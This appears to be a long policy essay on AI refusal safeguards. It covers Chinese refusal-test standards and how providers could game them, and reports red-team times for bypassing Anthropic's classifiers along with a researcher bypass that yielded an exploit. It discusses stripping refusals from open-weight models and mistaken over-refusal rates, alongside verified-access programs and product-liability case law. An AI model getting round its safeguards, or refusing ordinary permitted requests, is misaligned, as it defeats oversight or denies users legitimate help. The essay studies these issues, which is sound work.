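In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) published basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard with the same general approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally have to register it with the authorities, and the security assessment they submit is measured against the requirements.

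The 2024 text requires each provider to build two sets of test questions. The first has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. The provider tests the model on at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. The provider again tests the model on at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

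The easiest way for a Chinese chatbot to avoid saying something forbidden about politics is to refuse to discuss politics at all. The second set of questions, with its maximum refusal rate, guards against that. US state chatbot laws have no equivalent, so they don't penalize a company whose chatbot refuses far too much.

A limit of 5 percent is still very loose. In the invented AI service above, it would allow 50 million mistaken refusals to stop 9,500 harmful requests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test questions are about sensitive subjects and most real requests aren't. For the same reason, a score on this test is a poor measure of how often ordinary users are mistakenly refused.

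### Passing the test without reducing harm

The percentages cover each set of questions as a whole. If 20 of 500 dangerous questions concern one risk, a model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96 percent of the set. It could also refuse every harmless question about health, if there were only 20, and stay under the 5 percent limit. All questions count equally, so helping someone plan a terrorist attack lowers the model's score no more than repeating an insult does.

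Providers also write their own questions. One that wants an easy pass can fill the first set with crude requests that no model would answer and the second with school questions about rivers and dynasties, leaving out the hard cases where a poisoner and a worried parent ask the same thing. A provider could also train its model on the test questions or block any message that contains certain keywords, but neither would do much to stop a dangerous request in unfamiliar words.

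The standard's definition of harm is also a problem. Its must-refuse list includes incitement to overthrow the state and damage to the country's image, alongside terrorism and ethnic hatred. A model can score well by refusing to criticize the government, which protects the government more than the public. The scores measure only how well a model follows a list that someone chose, though they look neutral.

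Carmakers can cheat on tests too, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Unless it cheats this way, a carmaker that knows exactly what NHTSA's artificial breath contains still has to build a sensor that detects alcohol, and that sensor will probably detect alcohol in real breath too. But an AI developer that knows the test questions can teach its model the expected responses without making it any better at recognizing danger.

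A refusal standard should therefore not give developers the certainty that US law promises carmakers. A regulator could publish the subjects, the scoring method and last year's questions, but keep this year's questions secret. Developers would then have a good idea of whether their models would pass, but couldn't train them on the test questions. People outside the company, including toxicologists and nurses who know what a legitimate request in their field looks like, should write the questions and score the answers. Each serious risk should have its own minimum score, so that good results on insults can't make up for bad ones on nerve agents. The standard should also set a maximum rate of mistaken refusals for each profession whose requests are often refused.

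Such a test still wouldn't measure what share of real refusals are correct, because that depends on how rare dangerous requests are. To estimate that share, someone would have to review a random sample of conversations in which a service refused, with users' names removed. A few thousand would be enough to show whether 1 percent or 20 percent of refusals had a plausible reason, although reviewers would often have to guess what the user intended. They also couldn't see what the user did next, such as rewording the request or taking it to another model.

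## Do AI refusals hold, and do users go elsewhere?

After a refusal, some people give up, while others try to get around it or take the request to a different model. Getting past the safeguards on the strongest closed models (those that run only on servers their developers control) now takes skill and time, and it leaves a record. Switching models takes much less skill and time, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest closed ones.

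### What it takes to get past a refusal

Determined users can get around AI refusals, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build a model that nobody can trick. Safeguards change how much effort and skill it takes to trick a model, and how likely the developer is to notice.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026. Classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also offered outside hackers rewards for beating the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks.

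The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, got further. According to SC Media, its testers needed a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to get it to take several harmful steps in a row. They didn't get it to complete a long attack. AISI warned against treating these times as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods. An ordinary criminal would probably need longer than AISI's experts, but a well-funded group could spend months trying to get past the safeguards.

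Anthropic says it aims to make bypasses "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Owners of 1974 cars could permanently disable the seat belt interlock by unplugging it in private, whereas anyone trying to bypass Fable's safeguards has to use an account on a monitored service. Anthropic can also quickly block a working bypass by updating the classifier.

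Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such update, which came within weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

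When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The bypass was real, but it gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools,
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks,
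- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and
- how easily other people can find it.

A legal standard for refusals could likewise score each bypass by how much it gives users beyond what existing tools already provide. If a law counted every bypass equally, developers would have to work as hard to prevent one that reveals textbook material as one that reveals how to shut down a power grid. Regulators would also have to check what other models can do before deciding how serious a failure was.

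Safeguards don't improve steadily with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, reports no evidence of a bypass in the most severe category. But the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Claude Opus 5. The classifiers may make up for this in the areas they cover, but elsewhere users depend on the model's own training, which had become slightly less effective.

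Anthropic also changes which tasks it wants blocked. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which is similar to what led to Fable 5's withdrawal three months earlier. A statute that listed the forbidden tasks in June would no longer have matched the developer's judgment by September.

### Why refusals don't survive a download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it, and the developer's classifiers, logs and account controls don't come with the download.

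AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the loss is permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it onto their own machines. By contrast, a developer that discovers a dangerous weakness in a closed model can fix it or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

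A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with the model of that name. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training before releasing the weights, and compared the released model with a version trained without this filtering. The unfiltered version could write working exploits for 90.5 percent of a set of recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and the released model could still do so for 81 percent.

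Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded four times out of five. The skill seems to come largely from general programming ability, which nobody wants to remove. Moonshot produced these figures itself, on its own test. Filtering might work better for a subject like virology, where less of the dangerous knowledge overlaps with what ordinary users need, but the Moonshot experiment can't show that.

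### How long a mandate on closed models would delay access

A legislature could require open-weight developers to train their models to refuse, but it couldn't make the refusals last after a download. In practice the mandate would bind closed models, delaying access to a dangerous ability until an open-weight model caught up.

Several groups have measured this gap. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general ability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research group Epoch AI, including one for cybersecurity alone. AISI compared models on its own hacking tests.

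| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models, on average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

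The three-month figure slightly overstates the delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, and its weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, so anyone who wanted an unrestricted model that good waited about two months. The gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open-weight model had been released. Nobody knows yet how long it will take for one to match Fable 5.2, which was released on November 9.

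The delay is longer for hacking. AISI found that it was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since shrunk to roughly half a year. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest American closed models.

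Many people would wait longer than these figures suggest. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card take up to a year to match the best ones. But people can rent servers or use somebody else's copy, and the price won't stop them. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's model, though DeepSeek's got less far.

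### When a delay is worth having

The title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives the pessimistic conclusion that there is little point in restricting closed models when freely available ones have nearly caught up. This is too quick, because a lead of a few months can matter a great deal if defenders use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same help.

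Suppose a new ability would let criminals carry out ten attacks a month until defenders fix the underlying flaws, and the fixing takes eight months. If both sides get the ability on the same day, there are 80 attacks. If the criminals get it six months later, there are 20. If the fixing takes two years, the same delay cuts the number from 240 to 180. It prevents 60 attacks in both cases, but that is three quarters of the damage in one and only a quarter in the other. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that no criminal gets past the safeguards in the meantime.)

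A delay therefore helps most when defenders have early access and can act quickly. Software companies can sometimes do this, but they must get a fix to users as well as write it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders take weeks to deliver a fix, attackers may use it to find the flaw.

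Vaccines and stockpiles against biological weapons take much longer than six months to prepare, but even a short delay could be worth having, since a single attack might kill thousands of people. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but a general score doesn't show whether Kimi could give the same help. Legislators would learn more from testing open-weight models for this ability directly than from any estimate of the overall gap.

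The argument about delay hardly applies to harms that require no special ability. A chatbot doesn't need to be among the best to encourage a teenager's self-harm, and plenty of models that could do it are already available. For these harms, a refusal is useful only if people don't bother to look elsewhere. The comparisons between models show that substitutes exist, but they can't measure how many people switch to one after a refusal.

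Strict refusals may also push the most determined people to unmonitored systems. Anthropic can notice an account that keeps probing its safeguards, but it learns nothing about someone who gives up after one attempt and rents a server to run another model. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model, as Fable does, might reduce this effect a little, because a user who gets a decent answer has less reason to leave.

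### Stronger abilities for approved users

Developers have begun to restrict some abilities to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programs for security teams and life scientists. For a biologist whose ordinary questions trigger refusals, getting approved may be more useful than waiting for a better classifier.

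Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets three levels of access for security work. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals, who show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The middle level covers authorized test attacks on an organization's systems. A testing firm must show, for example, a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government. Some uses, including extortion and election interference, remain forbidden at every level.

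OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, which had two tiers by August, Blue and Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In November, OpenAI released a model for finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, which it describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first, because of fears that it could greatly help attackers.

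### How this differs from a court-ordered interlock

An alcohol interlock restricts a driver whom a court or agency has already linked to drunk driving. Verified access instead restricts everyone until they earn an exemption, much like a pilot's license. It suits rare and dangerous skills, where a few thousand specialists need access and most people lose nothing without it, but people wouldn't accept it for ordinary medical questions.

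The developer also decides who gets access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest level in two days and for the middle level in two weeks, though middle-level applications currently take longer. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A convicted driver, by contrast, can ask a higher court to look at the evidence. If a law made these programs the only route to some kinds of research, it should also provide an appeal to someone outside the company.

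The evidence applicants must provide favors established organizations. An independent researcher can't apply for the middle level, and a small testing firm without accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year in business. Cost kept many low earners in Washington State from installing interlocks, and paperwork could similarly keep capable people out of these programs.

Approved users could lend their access to someone else, much as a sober friend can blow into a drunk driver's interlock. To guard against this, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and frequent changes of access keys, and limits organizations to 75 approved users at the middle level and 25 at the highest.

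All this reduces users' privacy. A developer's log contains whatever people typed, which can reveal more than the breath readings and engine starts in an interlock's log. Most participants in Anthropic's program must let the company retain their data. Anthropic says that an outside firm, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

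Age checks collect less data if done well, because a chatbot company needs to know only whether a user is under 18. New York limits the loss of privacy by requiring an option without a government ID and deletion of the data afterwards. A mistake is also less serious, since an adult mistaken for a child can usually still use a restricted chatbot. But an age check covers only the person who opened the account, and someone else may be typing on a shared family computer.

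Account bans are closer to interlock orders, since they respond to something a person did. But Maryland's license restrictions applied to any car the person drove, while a ban from one AI company leaves every other company's models available. Developers could share lists of banned users, but they would have to exchange identity data, and one company's mistake would get an innocent person banned by all of them.

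In June 2026, the export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

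OpenAI agreed that month to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, quotes the company's objection that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default." Involving the government makes somebody other than the developer responsible for the decision, but applicants gain little if officials don't have to publish their criteria or hear appeals.

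### Testing whether refusals prevent harm

The tests above count blocked requests, bypasses and hours of effort, but they don't measure whether anyone outside the chat got hurt. Researchers could study interlocks because police and licensing agencies record arrests and crashes whether or not a car has one. An equivalent study of refusals would have to measure harm through records that the chatbot company doesn't control.

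Self-harm among teenagers is a good outcome to study because hospitals already record it. A developer planning a stricter safeguard could introduce it in stages, choosing at random which accounts get it first. Everyone would have it within a year, and existing protections such as crisis referrals would stay on throughout. Researchers would compare hospital visits between teenagers who had the safeguard and those still waiting for it. The comparison should still include teenagers who leave for another chatbot, just as the first Maryland trial included drivers who never installed their interlock.

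The study would have to be large. Suppose that one in 20 teenagers who go to hospital for self-harm had asked a chatbot about it beforehand, and that the new safeguard prevents a fifth of those visits. Visits among all teenagers would then fall by 1 percent. Researchers would need roughly 157,000 visits in each group to detect that change under the usual statistical standards. If they could follow only the teenagers who had asked a chatbot, they would need about 400 visits in each group.

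Following those teenagers means linking chatbot accounts to medical records. Families would have to agree to this, and those who do may not be typical. The researchers should also select teenagers by their first question on the subject, before the safeguard has responded, because the response could affect what they ask next. A cheaper version would assign regions different start dates for the safeguard and use only regional hospital totals. It would need no personal data but could detect only a large effect.

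Researchers can't run such a trial for weapons capable of mass killing, because attacks are too rare to count and nobody should switch off the safeguard for an experiment. They could instead give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills. One group would use a model that refuses to help, the other would use a model that helps, and both could also use the internet and any open-weight model. If the two groups did equally well, the refusal would have added little beyond inconvenience. If the first group took months longer or gave up, that would be fairly good evidence that refusals slow people down even when substitutes are available.

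Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but comparing regions wouldn't work because an attacker in one country can hit victims in another. As a simple first step, investigators could record whether an attacker used AI and, where they can tell, which model. Even incomplete records would begin to show whether attackers are getting past the safeguards on closed models or using models that have none.

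## When product law treats a missing safeguard as a defect

Someone hurt by a product can ask a court to rule that the product should have had a safeguard, even if no statute required one. Mashaw and Harfst argue that this suits American legal culture, in which courts and politicians tend to distrust advance restraints on conduct but accept compensation and punishment afterwards.

Claims that a product lacked a safeguard usually allege a design defect, meaning a fault in the product's plan that every unit shares. A loose brake hose on one car would be a manufacturing defect. State law governs most of these claims, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another. In the leading cases on cars and phones, courts have mostly declined to make companies block their customers' misconduct, but they have been more willing to let a claim proceed when the product allegedly gave people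 a reason to misbehave.

### The two tests

Under the older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test appears in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. It works well for a car that catches fire at a stoplight, since jurors don't need an engineer to know that this shouldn't happen. California has limited the test to cases like this since 1994.

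The consumer expectations test is much less helpful to someone complaining about a missing safeguard. Consumers know that cars can exceed the speed limit and that phones work in cars, so they don't expect the product to prevent either. Expectations also follow the market. Few car buyers expected an air bag in 1975 and nearly all do now, so the test is harder on a company that has fallen behind its rivals than on an industry that is careless as a whole.

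Under the newer test, in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe." The claimant normally has to identify a safer design that was feasible when the company sold the product, and show that it would have prevented or lessened their injury. In California, the claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

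Whether a safer design is "reasonable" depends partly on its cost. Georgia's highest court has listed factors for juries to consider, including how likely and severe the danger is, whether warnings work, the safer design's cost and adverse effects, and the product's convenience. In principle, then, a jury should weigh the inconvenience a safeguard causes as well as its price.

### A worked example

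Suppose a company sells a million phones, and drivers making video calls on them seriously injure 20 people a year. Each injury costs $500,000. The company could block video calls whenever the phone is moving at driving speed, but the phone can't tell a driver from a passenger. The company could instead show an "I'm a passenger" button and allow the call if the user presses it.

Each design costs $1 million a year and interrupts passengers 20 million times a year, or 20 times per phone. Each interruption causes the passenger annoyance worth 50 cents with a full lockout and 5 cents with the button. The lockout prevents only 12 of the 20 injuries because some drivers pick up another device, and the button prevents only six because some drivers claim to be passengers.

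| | Full lockout | Passenger button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of injuries prevented | $6 million | $3 million |
| Cost to the company | $1 million | $1 million |
| Nuisance to passengers | $10 million | $1 million |
| Net benefit | –$5 million | $1 million |

A claimant who says the phone should have had a full lockout ought to lose, while one who proposes the button has a good case, even though the lockout prevents twice as many injuries. But a claimant who proposes the button will find it harder to prove that the design would have prevented the injury. The button would have prevented only six of the 20 injuries, so the claimant must also persuade the jury that this particular driver wouldn't have pressed it.

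These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the least certain of them. If each blocked call cost a passenger 20 cents instead of 50, the full lockout would also have a net benefit of $1 million. A jury has no reliable way to choose between 20 cents and 50. The law firm newsletter McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) raises a similar problem for software in general, which is whether a "safer" design is simply less effective.

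### Crashes that a carmaker can foresee

Carmakers used to argue that they had no duty to make crashes survivable because nobody intends a car to crash. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966). The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), and most American courts have since followed *Larsen*.

Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering mechanism into his head. The steering shaft ran unbroken from just ahead of the front tires to the driver. Larsen claimed only that this design made his injuries worse, not that it caused the collision. The court held that a carmaker must use reasonable care in design to avoid exposing people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision. The company is liable only for the extra harm the design causes,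 and it has no duty to build an "accident-proof or fool-proof" car.

The Eighth Circuit reasoned that crashes are a normal part of using cars, whoever is at fault. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are eventually in a crash that injures or kills someone. A carmaker that knows this can't treat crashes as outside the car's intended use.

This ruling is important for car safety, but it gives limited support to anyone who wants cars to block their drivers. A better steering column costs the carmaker money, but it protects people without restricting what they can do or leaving any driver stranded.

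### Drivers who go far above the limit

The Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967) is about a safeguard that would have restricted drivers. Michael Bigham was driving a 1960 Chevrolet Impala at about 115 mph when he rear-ended the car Philip Schemel was in. Schemel argued that no one needs a car that goes that fast, that General Motors should have foreseen that somebody would drive it that way, and that its advertising encouraged speeding.

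The appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers." The danger of driving at 115 mph was neither hidden nor due to anything wrong with the car. The court also held that the company didn't have to conceal the car's power in its advertisements. The trial judge, in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (S.D. Ind. 1966), compared carmakers to makers of guns and knives, who don't have to make wrongful use impossible. Both courts thought safety standards were a job for legislators.

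Judge Roger Kiley dissented, arguing that the majority was wrong to consider the car's design and its advertising separately. He thought a jury could reasonably find General Motors careless if it built a car that could go far faster than any legal limit, left out a speed governor and then promoted the speed. General Motors replied that drivers need reserve power for passing. Kiley accepted that this might be a good answer, but wanted a jury to hear expert evidence on it. The British simulator study of speed limiters, in which a compulsory limit made some overtaking more dangerous, is the kind of evidence he meant.

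Another judge, Walter Cummings, called the advertising "reprehensible" but voted for General Motors, partly because Schemel hadn't claimed that Bigham ever saw it. Claimants often have this difficulty, because even if a company encourages bad driving in general, they must connect that encouragement to the driver who hit them.

The ruling is weaker now because it relied on Evans, which the Seventh Circuit overruled in 1977. The Eighth Circuit's point that carmakers know how people really use cars applies to speeding as well as to crashes. But a speed governor restricts every driver of the car, and the case for leaving the matter to legislators is stronger than it was for steering columns.

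### Phones that work while you drive

Two rulings from December 2018 concerned iPhones that Apple had sold without a lockout to disable functions such as texting while someone was driving. Apple had applied for a patent on such a lockout in 2008.

*Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), a California Court of Appeal case, arose from a crash on a Texas highway. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit a family's stopped car at highway speed and killed a five-year-old girl. The court rejected the negligence claims because Apple owed the family no duty of care to design the phone with a lockout. It rejected the remaining claims because the link between the missing lockout and the injuries was too remote for the law to hold Apple responsible (the missing lockout was not a "proximate cause").

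The court accepted that phone use by drivers would foreseeably cause accidents, and that the family had alleged enough to show that this crash wouldn't have happened with a lockout. But it thought the connection between Apple's conduct and the crash was too remote. In its view, Apple had made the driver's conduct possible in the same way that the maker of a map, a radio or a hot cup of coffee does. The court contrasted Apple with a police officer who orders a motorist to stop in the middle of a highway, because the officer's own act puts people in danger.

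The California Court of Appeal also worried that a duty to lock drivers out of their phones would force companies to prevent other people from using their phones in ways the legislature had chosen to allow. California lets drivers use phones hands-free and tap or swipe once on a mounted phone.

That worry seems overstated. The family's complaint concerned video calls at highway speed, and a lockout limited to those would not affect hands-free calls. The court described the claim as seeking a duty to make phones unusable while driving, which is much easier to reject. The difficulty of telling drivers from passengers is a better objection, but its weight depends on evidence the court never heard. According to federal figures in the complaint, crashes involving drivers distracted by phones killed 455 people and injured about 34,000 in 2013. The country had 396 million phone accounts a few years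 later, so very roughly one person was killed or injured per year for every 11,500 accounts. At that rate, a reasonable lockout might or might not be worth the nuisance.

In 2017, Apple added a feature that users can turn on to silence notifications while driving. The family wanted to rely on the feature in its case, but the court said it made no difference because the court had already assumed that Apple had the technology.

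In the second case, *Meador v. Apple, Inc.* (2018), a driver looked down at a text message on her iPhone 5 and caused a crash that killed two adults and paralyzed a child. The victims' representatives argued that a notification triggers an automatic, "neurobiological" compulsion to respond. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under Texas law such a response can't make the phone a cause in fact of the crash.

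The court held only that a federal court shouldn't extend Texas law to a new theory of causation. It didn't decide that leaving out the lockout was reasonable. Techdirt's *Fifth Circuit Says Apple Can't Be Held Liable For A Car Crash* (2018), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the court considered a comparison with a car seat that has no seat belt. The court found the comparison of limited use because a driver can make a phone safe by silencing it or switching it off, while a passenger can't do anything about a missing belt. The court also considered the liability of bars that serve drunk customers, but 600 Camp's *No “neurobiological” stop on the Erie Railway* reports that this comparison counted against the claim. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

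Texas courts still take a strict view of causation. In Werner v. Blake (2025), a pickup had suddenly crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a truck. The state's supreme court held that the truck's presence and speed were not a proximate cause of the injuries because they had only "furnished the condition" that made the injuries possible.

### A filter that displayed speed

Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, had a "Speed Filter" that let users put their current speed on a picture. Two courts allowed lawsuits over the filter to continue.

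In the first, a car carrying three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 mph and hit a tree at about 113, killing all three. One had opened the filter shortly before. Two of the families sued Snap, which makes Snapchat. They pointed out that the app gives users trophies and other rewards without saying how to earn them, and alleged that many users believed they would get one for recording 100 mph. Snap allegedly knew about this from news reports, an online petition, at least three earlier crashes and another lawsuit. It had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the families said the warnings didn't work.

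Snap relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, because the families blamed Snap for its own design, not for anyone's post. The court declined to rule on whether the families had adequately alleged that the design caused the crash. It also said they couldn't blame Snap for other users' speeding pictures that might have inspired the young men. In *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) predicted that the families would probably still lose.

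In the other case, Christal McGee was driving at 107 mph in Georgia when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. According to the complaint, she had just told her passengers she was "just trying to get the car to 100 m.p.h." for Snapchat. The lower courts dismissed the claim against Snap, and one held that a company has no duty to people injured by someone else's intentional misuse of its product.

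The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed this in 2022. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, it held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in choosing among alternative designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for intentional or wrongful use by a third party. How someone misused the product matters only as evidence of whether the company could have foreseen the danger. The Maynards had alleged enough about foreseeability for their case to continue, but the court didn't find that the filter was defective.

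In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman worries that the Georgia ruling exposes every internet service to liability when criminals misuse its tools, and that the court's technical analysis obscured important questions about free speech. The first worry is somewhat overstated, since a claimant must still prove that a safer design was reasonable and that the defect caused the injury. But a company may have to spend a lot on lawyers before it can contest either point.

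In both cases, the courts treated an app's design much like a physical product's. A Florida federal court later did the same with a chatbot's design in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025).

### Failing to stop misuse and encouraging it

The main difference between the phone cases and the Snapchat cases seems to be whether the product encouraged the dangerous driving. The California Court of Appeal stressed that "[n]othing that Apple did induced" the driver's recklessness. The Ninth Circuit said Snap was being sued over the predictable consequences of a design that allegedly encouraged dangerous behavior. A driver has to speed to record 100 mph on Snapchat, whereas a driver making a video call wants to talk to someone and happens to be in a car.

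The remedies also differ, because Apple would have had to add a block that applied to passengers as well as drivers, while Snap could have removed the filter. Some people would have missed the filter on trains and planes, but nobody needs to display their speed on a photograph. In the terms of the worked example, removing it would have caused almost no nuisance, so a small reduction in injuries would justify the change.

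Still, not all these courts adopted encouragement as a rule. The Georgia ruling depends on what the company could foresee, while the California court agreed that accidents were foreseeable but rejected the claim for other reasons. A claim over a missing lockout might survive longer in Georgia, although the claimant would still have to show causation. Encouragement is also a matter of degree. The victims' representatives in the texting case argued that the notification prompted the driver to look down, which is a kind of encouragement, and they lost at the first step.

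These six courts decided whether claims could go ahead, mostly by assuming that the claimants' allegations were true, and none was reviewing a jury's verdict. The rulings establish when a company may have to defend its design, but they provide little evidence of how often juries would find a missing safeguard defective.

### Safeguards that someone has disabled

In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), New York's highest court considered whether a manufacturer is liable for an injury after a customer disables its safeguard. A plastic-molding machine had a safety gate with an interlock that kept it from running while the gate was open. An employer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a worker's hand got caught in the machine. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a defective design because the machine was safe when sold. The manufacturer didn't have to design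 a safety feature that nobody could get around, even if it could foresee that customers would try.

New York has since qualified this. A manufacturer that deliberately makes a guard removable, so that customers can use the machine without it, may still be liable for the design. A manufacturer that knows customers remove a guard may have to warn of the danger. New Jersey and some other states go further and consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

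People often disabled the seat belt interlock by unplugging the seat sensor. In New York, an owner who did this would have little chance of holding the carmaker liable for the design. In a state where liability depends on whether the carmaker could have foreseen the change, the owner could at least argue that the plug was too easy to pull. The carmaker could reply that the owner had knowingly given up the protection, but that defense wouldn't work against a passenger who didn't know the sensor was unplugged.

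A rule based on foreseeability gives companies a reason to make safeguards harder to remove. It should also encourage them to make safeguards less annoying, since people rarely disable something they hardly notice.

### Safeguards sold as an option

Manufacturers sometimes offer a safeguard as an option. In Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), a school bus backed into a bus driver in the bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a backup alarm, but the bus company had declined it, partly because the noise would bother neighbors.

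New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer and set three conditions for this defense. The buyer must know the product well and know that the safety feature is available. The product must be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. And the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in their planned use.

A bus company with its own yard meets these conditions much more easily than someone buying a phone. Apple's driving feature is free, and most people can judge whether they text while driving, but the people they might hit have no say. The bus case partly shared this problem, since the company made the choice and its employee got hurt. New Jersey's highest court was less willing to leave such choices to employers. In a 1972 case about a punch press, it held that a manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by assuming the buyer would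 add a safety device.

A company's defense that it offered a safeguard as an option is strongest when the safeguard is useful in some settings and a nuisance in others, and weak when nearly every user should have it and the company charges extra for it.

### Designs that a regulation allows

A company that followed every federal rule can still face a claim. Under the 1966 law that created federal car safety standards, compliance "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law," or judge-made law. A standard therefore usually sets a minimum, and a jury can treat compliance as evidence of care but need not accept it as proof.

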